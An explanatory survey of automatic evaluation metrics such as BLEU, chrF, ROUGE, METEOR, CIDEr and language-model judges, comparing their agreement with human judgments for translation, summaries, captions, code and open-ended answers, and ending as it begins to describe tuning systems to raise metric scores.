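Reference-based scoring is harder to justify when a system writes better than the person who supplied the reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT evaluations in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Over the three years, 19% to 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair.

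Kim and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into good references and scored the same translations again. Reversing a negation lowered chrF by an average of 5.3 points out of 100, while typing errors lowered it by 19.7. The typing errors affected between 30% and 90% of the text, so a character-based score was bound to fall further. But the reversed negation is the more serious error because it makes the reference contradict the source.

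They also looked for the effect of natural errors in 288 English-German segments with two human translations. One translation was free of marked errors in every segment, and they scored it with the other as the reference. Its average chrF was 59.9 where the reference was also free of marked errors and 52.2 where it wasn't. The errors may not have caused this drop, since scores from a metric that uses no references also fell. The segments with flawed references were probably harder to translate or to score.

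Language models could supply cleaner references at little cost. In *References Matter*, three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents, and Claude 3.5's summaries scored at least as well as the human-written ones on all four qualities rated. The paper also describes work by Tang and colleagues (2024), who used language models to produce more varied references and found that metric scores then agreed better with human judgments.

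However, *References Matter* found less variety in the models' summaries than in the human ones, and warns that using them as references could introduce biases that are still largely unknown. N-gram metrics would probably favour systems that word things like the model that wrote the references, much as literal references favour literal translations. A model scored against its own output, or trained on the same model-written text, would have the greatest advantage.

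## Choosing a metric for translation: agreement with human judgments

In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-English translation, human judges rated one entry above all the others, but BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues used the case to argue that researchers relied too heavily on BLEU. Across seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation (R²) in adequacy ratings and 0.2% in fluency ratings. Without the entry that the judges rated highest, those figures rose to 87% and 74%.

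The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then edited the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch, the paper's lead author, had a stake in the argument because he had written the description of the edited entry for NIST, but the ratings came from NIST's own evaluation.

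One sentence shows how the two rankings differed. In the reference translation, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. The edited entry used "will not attend", and two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and got 3 and 2. Yet the two translations had similar n-gram matches, with 27 words and ten 4-grams for the second-ranked system and 24 words and twelve 4-grams for the edited entry.

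The human translators in BLEU's original validation may have made its correlation look strong, while here one human-assisted entry made it look weak.

### Rule-based and statistical systems

Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran their own test on French-English translations of European Parliament debates. They compared Systran, a commercial rule-based program, with two statistical systems trained on earlier debates, one on 14–15 million words per language and the other on 1/64 of that. They included the system trained on less data because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far better than its BLEU score implied.

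Part of this gap may come from the choice of text. The statistical systems had learned the wording of parliamentary debates, so they were more likely to match it in the references.

The paper concludes that BLEU is suitable for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. It advises against using BLEU to compare very different systems or to detect improvements that affect few sentences. It also suggests revisiting methods that researchers dropped because they did not raise BLEU scores, such as identifying which sense of a word is meant.

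BLEU is safer for comparing similar systems because their translations tend to be alike in length and vocabulary. Its errors then affect both scores about equally and largely cancel out in the difference. But BLEU can still misrank similar systems. In the English-German experiment by Freitag and colleagues, people preferred one version of a system to another that scored almost five BLEU points higher.

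### New ways to test the metrics

Outliers such as the edited NIST entry can distort Pearson's r. From 2021 to 2023, WMT instead used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order. Kocmi and colleagues had applied it in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). An outlier affects only the pairs it belongs to, so BLEU would have misordered at most five of the 21 pairs because of the edited NIST entry.

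The 2022 report on WMT's metrics task was subtitled "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust". Researchers still cite the report, for instance in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), a study of how to test translation metrics. In the task's 2024 round, BLEU's average agreement with human judgments was 0.589, lower than the 0.650 of a baseline that uses only the translation, without the source or a reference.

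Pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie and a large gap alike, so WMT replaced it in 2024 with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives one p-value for the human ratings and another for the metric's scores:

agreement = 1 − |human p − metric p|

Suppose two systems show no clear difference in human ratings (p = 0.50), but one is strongly favoured in metric scores (p = 0.05). The metric gets 0.55 for that pair. If the human p-value were 0.02, it would get 0.97. The metric's final score is the average over all pairs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls this method a heuristic, because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference.

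### BLEU's recovery in 2025

BLEU did much better in the 2025 results. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters on the output of about 20 systems per language pair. The table covers the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The middle column repeats the system-level test without the translation systems that were probably tuned to a metric.

| Metric | Basis | System level | Without tuned systems | Segment level |
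|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language-model judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | language-model judge | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | neural similarity to the reference | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared characters | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | shared words | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
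| Sentinel-cand | sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |

BLEU beat two well-known trained metrics at both levels. Its system-level score under ordinary pairwise accuracy was 0.767, so the result isn't due to the new measure. Twenty systems form 190 pairs. BLEU would put about 44 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 29 for GPT-4.1 and about 57 for COMET-22.

The tuned systems explain much more. Without them, COMET-22 matches BLEU and MetricX-25 comes close. BLEU's figure hardly changes, probably because few developers now tune their systems to it. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that BLEU is better than trained metrics at evaluating ordinary translations.

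The choice of test material may also have helped. The organisers picked difficult, paragraph-length texts, and people rated only the half that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This ensured that the translations differed in wording, the only kind of difference overlap metrics can detect.

BLEU and chrF depended more on good references than the language-model judges did. People ranked the human reference above every system in five language pairs, but in the middle of the field in three others. In those three, system-level agreement with human judgments was 0.15 lower for both BLEU and chrF, only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1, and as much as 0.20 higher for some weaker judges. The quality of the references may not be the only cause, because the three pairs were translations into Russian, Chinese and German, for which language models have plenty of training text.

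The segment-level figures give the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric ordered as people did, with ties counted as a possible answer. Another baseline, which sees only the source, gives every translation of a text the same score, so it always predicts a tie. It was right 19% of the time, which implies that people tied about 19% of the pairs. Ordering pairs at random, without ties, would then be right about 40% of the time. BLEU's 54% is a modest improvement on that.

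Claude 4 scored 35%, which is worse than random, even though it was among the best at ranking systems. This is probably because it gave many competing translations identical scores. The test can count small score differences as ties, but it can't break ties between identical scores.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 round used a different segment-level measure, and the judges' apparent weakness disappeared. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces the official results for eight language pairs. The new segment-level measure is the Pearson correlation between differences in human ratings and differences in metric scores, where each difference is between two translations of the same text.

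| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

The judges lead at both levels, but chrF is only 0.034 behind the better judge at the system level. The gap is four times as large for individual passages. We can't tell from these figures how much the judges improved between the two rounds, because the models, language pairs and measure all changed.

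In the human evaluation behind these figures, raters marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released ratings.

In earlier rounds of WMT, professionals translated the references from scratch. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 references would instead come from edited machine translations or from synthetic generation and selection. An edited translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so overlap metrics may favour that system and others with similar wording.

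Lavie and colleagues did not include METEOR among their baselines, and *Hy-MT3* lists no 2026 result for it, so the evidence for choosing METEOR over BLEU is older. METEOR agreed with human judgments clearly better than BLEU in its own developers' tests, but only slightly better on the 2019 English-German systems.

### How large a difference should be

A researcher usually has just two scores and wants to know whether the gap between them means anything. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large it must be for an 80% chance that people also see a significant difference. They separately estimated how large it must be for an 80% chance that the metric's own difference is statistically significant:

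| Metric | Significant to people | Significant by the metric |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

A gain of 1.5 BLEU points will usually pass a significance test, but it is well below the gap that reliably corresponds to a human preference. For all four metrics, that gap is three to four times the one needed for statistical significance. Whichever metric is used, a significance test can't rule out a consistent bias.

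Many researchers treat a gain of 0.5 BLEU as meaningful, but that is too small to pass even a significance test on BLEU itself. These thresholds apply only if both scores use the same tokenization and other settings. They were also derived from data pooled across 14 language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

### The case for keeping BLEU

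BLEU's cost advantage is greatest when researchers reuse an old test set, because a new one needs new reference translations. The 2025 task had no references for translation from English into Italian or Maasai, so BLEU could not score those pairs. GEMBA-v2, which uses a small version of GPT-4.1 and needs no references, reached a system-level agreement with human judgments of 0.764 on them.

Reproducibility is a stronger argument, since a language-model judge may score the same text differently each time. The Hunyuan team had its judge, TransRubric, score each of 651 translations ten times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation per translation averaged 3.3 points. The variation matters less for whole systems, because averaging over 651 translations reduces it to about 0.2 points if the errors are independent.

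Scores from ten professional annotators varied far more, with an average standard deviation of 15.6, though this compares differences between ten people with variation in a single judge's repeated scores. Consistent scores can also be wrong, as BLEU's were for Systran.

The third argument is that BLEU contains no model that might score its own writing too highly. *Hy-MT3* may show this bias in its TransRubric scores, which average the verdicts of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. Among the systems that reason before answering, TransRubric ranks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first, with 94.1 points to 92.1 for the runner-up. A judge based on an OpenAI model ranks it fourth and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first. This is only weak evidence of self-preference, because the two scoring methods differ in other ways and DeepSeek's rank hardly changes when the systems answer directly.

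BLEU is also biased, because it favours the system whose wording is closest to the reference. But it is independent of the neural metrics that developers now use to build their systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. A metric that wasn't used to choose the translations is a useful check on these rankings.

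Overlap metrics also work in languages for which trained metrics have little or no data. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, Kocmi and colleagues used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, because nobody knew how reliable the other metrics were. Lavie and colleagues later tested how well each metric detected disastrous Bhojpuri translations, which people had rated below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, using the best possible threshold for each metric:

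| Rater | F1 |
|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 78% |
| Claude 4 | 61% |
| COMETKiwi, a trained metric that needs no reference | 58% |
| BLEU | 39% |
| chrF | 36% |
| COMET-22 | 30% |

BLEU did better than one trained metric but much worse than another, and worse than a general language model. For Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong alphabet, BLEU's F1 was 18%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1. This is puzzling, because a text in Latin letters should share almost no words with a Cyrillic reference. A lack of training data isn't enough reason to assume BLEU is the best choice.

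Gao and colleagues suggest a more modest role for automatic metrics, as a way to get more out of a small number of human ratings. People rate a sample of the translations, and the metric scores both the sample and a much larger set. In its simplest form, the estimate of how far system A leads system B is:

lead = metric's lead on the large set + (human lead on the sample − metric's lead on the sample)

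Suppose people put A ahead by 5.0 points on the sample. A's lead on the metric is 2.6 points on the sample but only 2.0 on the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to suit A. The corrected lead is 2.0 + (5.0 − 2.6) = 4.4. If the metric always overrates A by the same amount, that error is in both the 2.0 and the 2.6, so it cancels out.

The full method also sets how much weight the metric gets. When the large set is much bigger than the sample, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences on the same segments. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%, and 0.6 saves about 36%.

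In tests on WMT data from 2022 to 2024, adding BLEU scores to human ratings narrowed the confidence intervals, and adding MetricX scores narrowed them substantially more. Using a metric without human ratings was risky, since the 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings raised that share to nearly 95%.

### Translations of a set length

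Subtitles and dubbing sometimes need a translation shorter than the reference. BLEU's brevity penalty would lower the score of a translation that was meant to be short, so researchers often remove it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Length-Controllable Machine Translation* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this version of BLEU and 17 other metrics. Two systems translated 270 sentences in each direction between English and Chinese, at 80% and 50% of the reference length. Three annotators rated how well each output kept the main information for its length.

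These are averages over the four combinations of direction and length:

| Metric | System level, Pearson's r | Segment level, Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BLEU without its brevity penalty | 0.18 | – |

BLEU came last at the system level, but removing the brevity penalty probably isn't the main reason. If every output were half as long as its reference, the penalty would multiply every score by 0.37 and leave the ranking unchanged. ROUGE's precision and recall also gave similar results, as expected when lengths are nearly fixed.

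The larger problem is that n-gram precision doesn't distinguish a good condensation from a sentence that stops early. The truncated committee output would score 1.00 without the brevity penalty. Cheng and colleagues included sentences cut off in the same way to check that annotators were paying attention, and annotators gave these a zero in 606 of 720 ratings. Without the penalty, BLEU would give 1.00 to every one of these sentences with at least four words when scored against the full sentence.

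All the correlations are low, partly because the test was hard. Cheng and colleagues had only two translation systems, so they created many artificial ones by mixing the outputs of the two, and such mixtures differ little in quality. The annotators also disagreed about translations into English. Excluding the cut-off sentences, the average correlation between one annotator and the others was about 0.3 for translations into English, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for translations into Chinese. The study supports BLEURT and COMET over BLEU for this task, but it did not test METEOR.

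## Choosing a metric for summaries, captions, code and open-ended answers

A translator has to convey everything in the source, so two good translations usually share much of their wording. But two good summaries can cover different facts, two working programs may share almost no lines, and two good answers to "What is the least stressful job?" can name different jobs. Overlap with a reference therefore becomes less informative as the number of acceptable outputs grows.

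| Task | What a good output must do | Most suitable overlap score | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Select the main points and report them correctly | ROUGE or METEOR, at equal lengths | Ratings by people who have the source |
| Image caption | Describe the picture | METEOR or CIDEr, with several references | Comparison with the image |
| Code | Work | None | Running it |
| Short factual answer | Contain the right fact | ROUGE-L recall | Checking the fact |
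| Open-ended answer | Respond sensibly to the question | None | Human ratings |

### How much people agree about a summary

A single reference summary reflects one person's idea of what matters. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked people to summarize 100 news articles, which averaged about 17 sentences, and highlight the sentences they had relied on. At least one of five people highlighted an average of 5.4 sentences per article, but three or more agreed on an average of only 0.6. All five agreed on about three sentences across all 100 articles.

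People agreed more when the summaries had to answer three given questions. Three or more people then agreed on an average of 1.4 sentences per article, and all five agreed on about 25 sentences across the set. Overlap scores should be more informative if the systems and the people writing the references know what the summary is for.

### Tests on older summarizers

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, tested metrics separately on four qualities. Three experts rated summaries of 100 news articles by 16 neural systems for coherence (whether the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). The table shows Kendall's τ between the system rankings, using 11 references per article:

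| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Most of these metrics correlate most weakly with coherence, as expected, since sentence order barely affects their scores. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, so if there are no ties, ROUGE-1's τ of 0.25 means that it ranked about 45 pairs in the wrong order.

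METEOR did better than ROUGE and BLEU on three of the four qualities, but the differences are uncertain because so few systems were compared. Deutsch and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation with relevance on this dataset. METEOR may also have done better because it favours longer output. Summary length alone correlated with consistency (τ = 0.43), probably because systems that copied whole sentences wrote more.

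ROUGE-2 did best in a second study, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). The researchers divided each of 100 reference summaries into about ten short facts, and crowd workers marked which ones they could infer from each of 25 systems' summaries. One reference about a football match contained 13 facts. The summary by the language model BART conveyed seven, including the score, but left out that the winners had reached the semi-finals.

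Like the coverage scores in the DUC evaluations, this kind of rating favours recall-based metrics. A summary also gets no credit for important facts that the reference omits, and it isn't checked against the article. In the analysis by Deutsch and colleagues, ROUGE's correlation (τ) with these fact-based scores was 0.73, compared with 0.45 for the relevance ratings in *SummEval*.

The correlations fell to 0.00 and 0.08 respectively for pairs of systems within half a ROUGE-1 point of each other, a typical gain in published research. Only about 24 pairs on *SummEval* are that close, so its exact figure is uncertain.

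How well a metric matches human scores also depends on which systems are compared. Some of the 25 systems copied sentences from the article, while others wrote their own. When Bhandari and colleagues compared only the best systems of both kinds, every metric's correlation with the human scores weakened. ROUGE-2 still correlated well with them when the comparison included only the best systems that wrote their own sentences. ROUGE-2 is therefore safer for comparing summarizers of the same kind, as BLEU is for translation systems.

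### Why overlap says little about factual consistency

The correlations with consistency in *SummEval* look surprisingly high for metrics that don't use the source article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most of the systems copied heavily from the articles. A copied sentence is normally true to the article and also tends to share long word sequences with the reference. The average length of the copied passages, which doesn't involve the references, had a τ of 0.65 with consistency, higher than METEOR's.

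Most of the systems were also nearly tied on consistency. Of the 17 systems whose ratings the paper lists, 12 scored between 4.8 and 5 out of 5. Kendall's τ gives tiny differences like these as much weight as large ones.

Two summarization systems scored 0.399 on ROUGE-1 despite one of the larger gaps in consistency ratings. A baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article was rated 4.98, while Improve-abs, which wrote its own sentences, was rated 3.27.

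Kryściński and colleagues give an example of such an error. An article reported that a teacher, Brady Olson, had tackled a student who opened fire at a school. One model's summary began "Brady Olson, a Washington High School teacher at North Thurston High" and continued "opened fire on Monday morning". This makes the rescuer the gunman, yet all 16 words and 14 of the 15 bigrams occur in the article's first two sentences. The exception is "high opened", where the model joined the teacher's description to the student's action. Even a comparison with the source article would miss this error if it only counted matching words and bigrams.

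Correlations are also much lower for single summaries than for whole systems. *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021) compared metrics with the expert ratings of 1,700 summaries in *SummEval*. For BLEU, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, correlations with consistency were at most 0.13. Correlations with relevance were somewhat higher, reaching 0.28 for ROUGE-1.

ROUGE can score a false medical report above a correct one. If a radiologist's reference is "there is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion", meaning no collapsed lung and no fluid around the lungs, the false report "there is pneumothorax and pleural effusion" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.77. The correct report "both lungs are expanded with no fluid around them" scores only 0.13, because "no" is the only word it shares with the reference. For clinical text, it makes more sense to check each finding or have clinicians rate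 the reports than to rely on overlap.

SummaC, an automatic method, tests consistency more directly by using a neural network to judge whether the source implies each statement in the summary. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a τ of 0.65 between SummaC and human ratings on *SummEval*, and 0.70 on summaries of scientific papers. But the correlation was negligible on summaries of patents, so researchers should test even a specialised method on their own kind of text.

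### Summaries written by language models

Language models rephrase more freely than older systems, so word overlap with a reference is a poorer guide to the quality of their output. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older systems trained specifically to summarize, even though GPT-3 had much lower ROUGE scores.

*References Matter* compared the metrics with ratings of summaries written by four language models. The 48 documents came from 12 genres, and each had five human-written reference summaries. For single summaries, the correlations were weak or nonexistent. Using more references did not improve them, although it had for the older systems from *SummEval*.

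The raters scored most of the language models' summaries highly, with average relevance between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5 for the four models. When the summaries vary so little in quality, a metric has smaller differences to detect, and disagreements between raters affect the correlations more. The low correlations may therefore exaggerate how much worse the metrics have become.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 14 metrics on seven datasets and found that BLEU correlated negatively with accuracy (τ = −0.61) on summaries of scientific papers. This is weaker evidence against BLEU than it seems, because the summaries came from 12 systems, most of them older models. The paper also describes its approach as evaluation without references. If it compared the summaries with their source documents, its overlap scores measured how much the summaries copied from those documents. For ROUGE-L on *SummEval*,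 it reports a τ of 0.55, while the highest value Fabbri and colleagues found was 0.26.

One paper's new dataset of 180 patent summaries generated by six models shows a risk that ROUGE will reward copied text. Three of the models copied long phrases or whole sentences. Their summaries had high ROUGE scores, but the human raters, three students in engineering and computer science, gave them low marks for clarity.

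Language-model judges were better than the older metrics at rating how well summaries were written. On *SummEval*, their fluency scores reached a correlation of τ = 0.76 with human ratings. On the patents, one judge ranked the systems for coverage in the same order as people did, though six systems give only 15 pairs to compare. The judges were inconsistent on long documents, where their scores for accuracy barely correlated with human ratings.

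METEOR is a reasonable choice for a researcher who needs a metric that takes little compute and has only one reference per document. *References Matter* suggests it as a compromise because its rankings depend less on the choice of reference, and it did comparatively well in *SummEval*. The summaries being compared should be about the same length, and someone still needs to check their facts.

### Image captions

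A caption is typically one short sentence, and many datasets provide several human captions for each image. Short sentences are difficult for BLEU because they contain few long n-grams. Take these two descriptions of the same photograph:

- candidate: "a man rides a horse on the beach"
- reference: "a person riding a horse by the sea"

Four of the candidate's eight words match, but "a horse" is the only matching bigram and no trigrams match, so BLEU is zero without smoothing. METEOR also matches "rides" with "riding" because they have the same stem. With five matches in three chunks, the 2005 formula gives 0.625 × 0.892 = 0.56, even without matching synonyms.

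METEOR's ability to score a single short sentence is a good reason to prefer it to BLEU for captions. Another advantage, when there are several references, is that METEOR can't combine phrase matches from different people's captions, whereas BLEU can.

METEOR's original formula gives as much credit for matching "a" as for matching "horse". Researchers developed CIDEr for captions partly to correct this. It counts n-grams of one to four words, gives less weight to those that are common across the dataset, and measures the cosine similarity between the weighted counts for the candidate and the reference. If half the captions in a dataset contain "a man", matching that phrase adds little compared with matching a rarer word such as "horse".

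CIDEr suits a collection of many short descriptions, but not every task. On the news summaries in *SummEval*, its correlation with human ratings (Kendall's τ) was only 0.12 for coherence and −0.19 for consistency.

Other methods depend less on wording. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relationships that captions mention, so it can give credit for "horse" and for someone riding it. CLIPScore needs no reference. It uses a neural network trained on images and their captions to measure how well the text fits the picture. It can therefore reward a correct detail that none of the human captions mention, such as a dog in the background, which BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR would treat as surplus words.

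### Code

Code has to work, and a small change can break it. Suppose a program should calculate the average of a list of numbers:

| Version | Code | Works? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `return sum(values) / len(values)` | yes | 1.00 |
| Candidate 1 | `return sum(values) * len(values)` | no | 0.66 |
| Candidate 2 | `return statistics.mean(values)` | yes | 0 |

The first candidate multiplies where it should divide. If each name and symbol counts as a token, it still matches nine of the reference's ten tokens and three of its seven 4-grams. The second candidate calls the averaging function in Python's statistics module and works once the program has imported that module, but it shares no 4-grams with the reference. ROUGE-1 F1 is also higher for the broken candidate, at 0.90 compared with 0.47.

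Running the code shows which candidate is correct. Given the list 2 and 4, the second candidate returns the correct answer, 3, while the first returns 12. A researcher can run a set of such tests for each problem and report the share of problems where the program passes every test. This method accepts any working solution, however it is written.

The tests must include inputs that expose errors, though. A test on a list containing only the number 5 would miss the bug, because the broken version multiplies by one and correctly returns 5. Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is readable or secure, and some fragments can't be tested alone because they need the rest of a large program to run.

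Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, suggest that a score like BLEU could serve as a first check on generated code, but warn that it can't measure whether the code works. Using BLEU this way is most defensible when the output can be written in only a few ways, as with a short database query in a fixed style. Even then, running the query is better if a test database is available.

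Combining several overlap scores doesn't solve the problem. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes a 2021 study that compared combinations of metrics with human judgments of generated code and found none satisfactory. Using a language model as the judge instead may not help much either, since such judges struggled to outperform conventional metrics on generated code in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025).

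### Descriptions of code

Programmers also use language models to write code comments and commit messages. These are short texts for human readers, so running tests can't show how good they are, and people can describe the same function in many ways.

The evidence on how to score code summaries is mixed. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* found that conventional metrics clearly beat language-model judges on this task. But the metrics' Pearson and Spearman correlations with human scores were below 0.5, and most of the judges' correlations were below 0.3. The conventional metrics had trouble with paraphrases, which are common in code summaries.

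*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a research review, reports more favourable results for language models as judges. In one study of commit messages, people preferred the language model's message to all others, including those written by programmers, in 78% of cases. BLEU and ROUGE scores agreed only weakly with these preferences. Another study found strong agreement between GPT-4 and human raters on commit messages.

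The choice of judge or the type of text could explain the conflict. Either way, before using an automatic score for code descriptions, researchers should compare it with human ratings of at least a small sample. If people prefer the model's messages to the programmers' own, using the programmers' messages as references also artificially limits the model's score.

### Short answers and longer explanations

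In question answering, the number of acceptable answers depends on the question. If it asks for a date or a name, a program can check whether the answer contains it. ROUGE-L recall does this when the reference is one word. Santilli and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters better than any other overlap score they tested. Rudd and colleagues recommend ROUGE for questions where the reference contains several terms that a good answer must include.

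This becomes less reliable when the reference is a full explanation. Rudd and colleagues give a 54-word reference about the purpose and results of the Apollo 11 mission, along with several candidate answers. They don't calculate any scores, but counting identical words gives these values of ROUGE-1:

| Answer | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False: the mission landed on Mars | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| True paraphrase | 0.39 | 0.42 |
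| True, but only one sentence | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Irrelevant: advances in aircraft design | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The false answer keeps the reference's phrasing and the astronauts' names, so it easily scores highest. The single sentence can't have a ROUGE-L recall above 0.20, because only 11 of the reference's 54 words match. This contradicts Rudd and colleagues' suggestion that a recall-based score such as ROUGE-L might rate the sentence reasonably well because it covers the main event.

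### Open-ended questions

Dialogue systems constantly face questions that have no single right answer. If someone asks "Do you want to see a film tonight?", both "Sure, what's on?" and "Sorry, I have to work" are sensible replies, though they have no words in common. If one is the reference, it is almost useless for judging the quality of the other.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tested how informative overlap scores are for open-ended answers. They collected questions from AskReddit, a forum where people ask for opinions and experiences, and had five language models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each in under 50 words. After they removed questions that any model had declined to answer, 11,528 remained. They scored each answer against every direct reply in the forum thread (a median of 14) and kept the best match.

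As a control, they shuffled the answers, so that each was scored against replies to a different question. The table shows the scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Metric | Range for the five models | Average for shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words only) | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |
| BLEU-4 | 2.3–3.8 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 22.2–25.1 | 15.2 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 5.4–7.2 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |

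When answers are shuffled so that each is paired with the wrong question, they still get about three quarters of the BLEU-1 score of correctly paired answers. The shuffled answers scored between 15.6 and 17.6 on BLEU-1, depending on the model, and most of the matching words are probably common ones. On ROUGE-2, shuffled answers get only about a quarter of the score of correctly paired answers.

All five metrics did distinguish real answers from shuffled ones on average, but they were much worse at distinguishing the models from each other. The models' BLEU-1 scores are within 1.5 points, while the standard deviation from question to question was between 7 and 12 points. The ranking also depends on how the researcher combines the scores for the many replies:

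| Model | Average words | BLEU-1, best match | BLEU-1, average over replies | ROUGE-L, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| Granite 3.1 | 32.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 16.7 |
| Mistral | 27.3 | 21.7 | 7.4 | 18.1 |
| Falcon 3 | 15.1 | 22.6 | 6.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 11.9 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 21.1 |

Falcon ranks first on BLEU-1 when only the best-matching reply counts but fourth when every reply counts, and Qwen drops from second to last. The likely reason is length. A short answer can closely match one short reply, but the average reply has 19 words, and against a reply that long, BLEU's brevity penalty lowers a 12-word answer's score to 56% of its precision. Neither ranking is good evidence that one model gives better answers.

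Taking the average over replies doesn't solve the problem of shuffled answers either. They still get about three quarters of the real BLEU-1 score.

Krishnappa and colleagues also had three language models rate the answers' relevance to the questions from 1 to 5. Real answers averaged between 4.1 and 4.6, while answers shuffled onto the wrong questions averaged 1.2. The ratings therefore separated the two groups much more clearly than word overlap did.

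However, the judges gave the five models nearly the same ratings for how well their answers reflected the replies in the thread. The relevance ratings differed more, but they tended to be higher for models with longer answers. The models may have been about equally good, and without human ratings, the experiment doesn't prove that overlap scores missed real differences in quality.

The shuffled answers are a useful control for any task, and they take almost no extra work because the researcher already has the outputs and references. A BLEU-1 score of 22 is much weaker evidence of agreement with the forum's replies when answers to other people's questions score 17.

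## What happens when systems are trained to raise these scores

Researchers test these metrics by comparing scores with human judgments, but only on the kinds of text that existing systems write. Training a system to raise a score pushes it towards whatever text scores highest, even if the tests included nothing like it. A metric that ranks finished systems well can therefore be a poor training target.

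### Tuning a statistical translation system

Before neural networks took over, a statistical translation system rated each possible translation by adding up several numbers, such as how probable the English was and how many words it had. Each number had a weight, and the standard way to set the weights was minimum error rate training. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, describe it as a loop:

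1. The system uses its current weights to list the best translations of each sentence in a tuning set (up to 1,000 per sentence in their experiments).
2. A program searches for weights that would put translations with a higher BLEU score at the top of the lists.
3. The system makes new lists with these weights, and the search continues over the old and new lists together.

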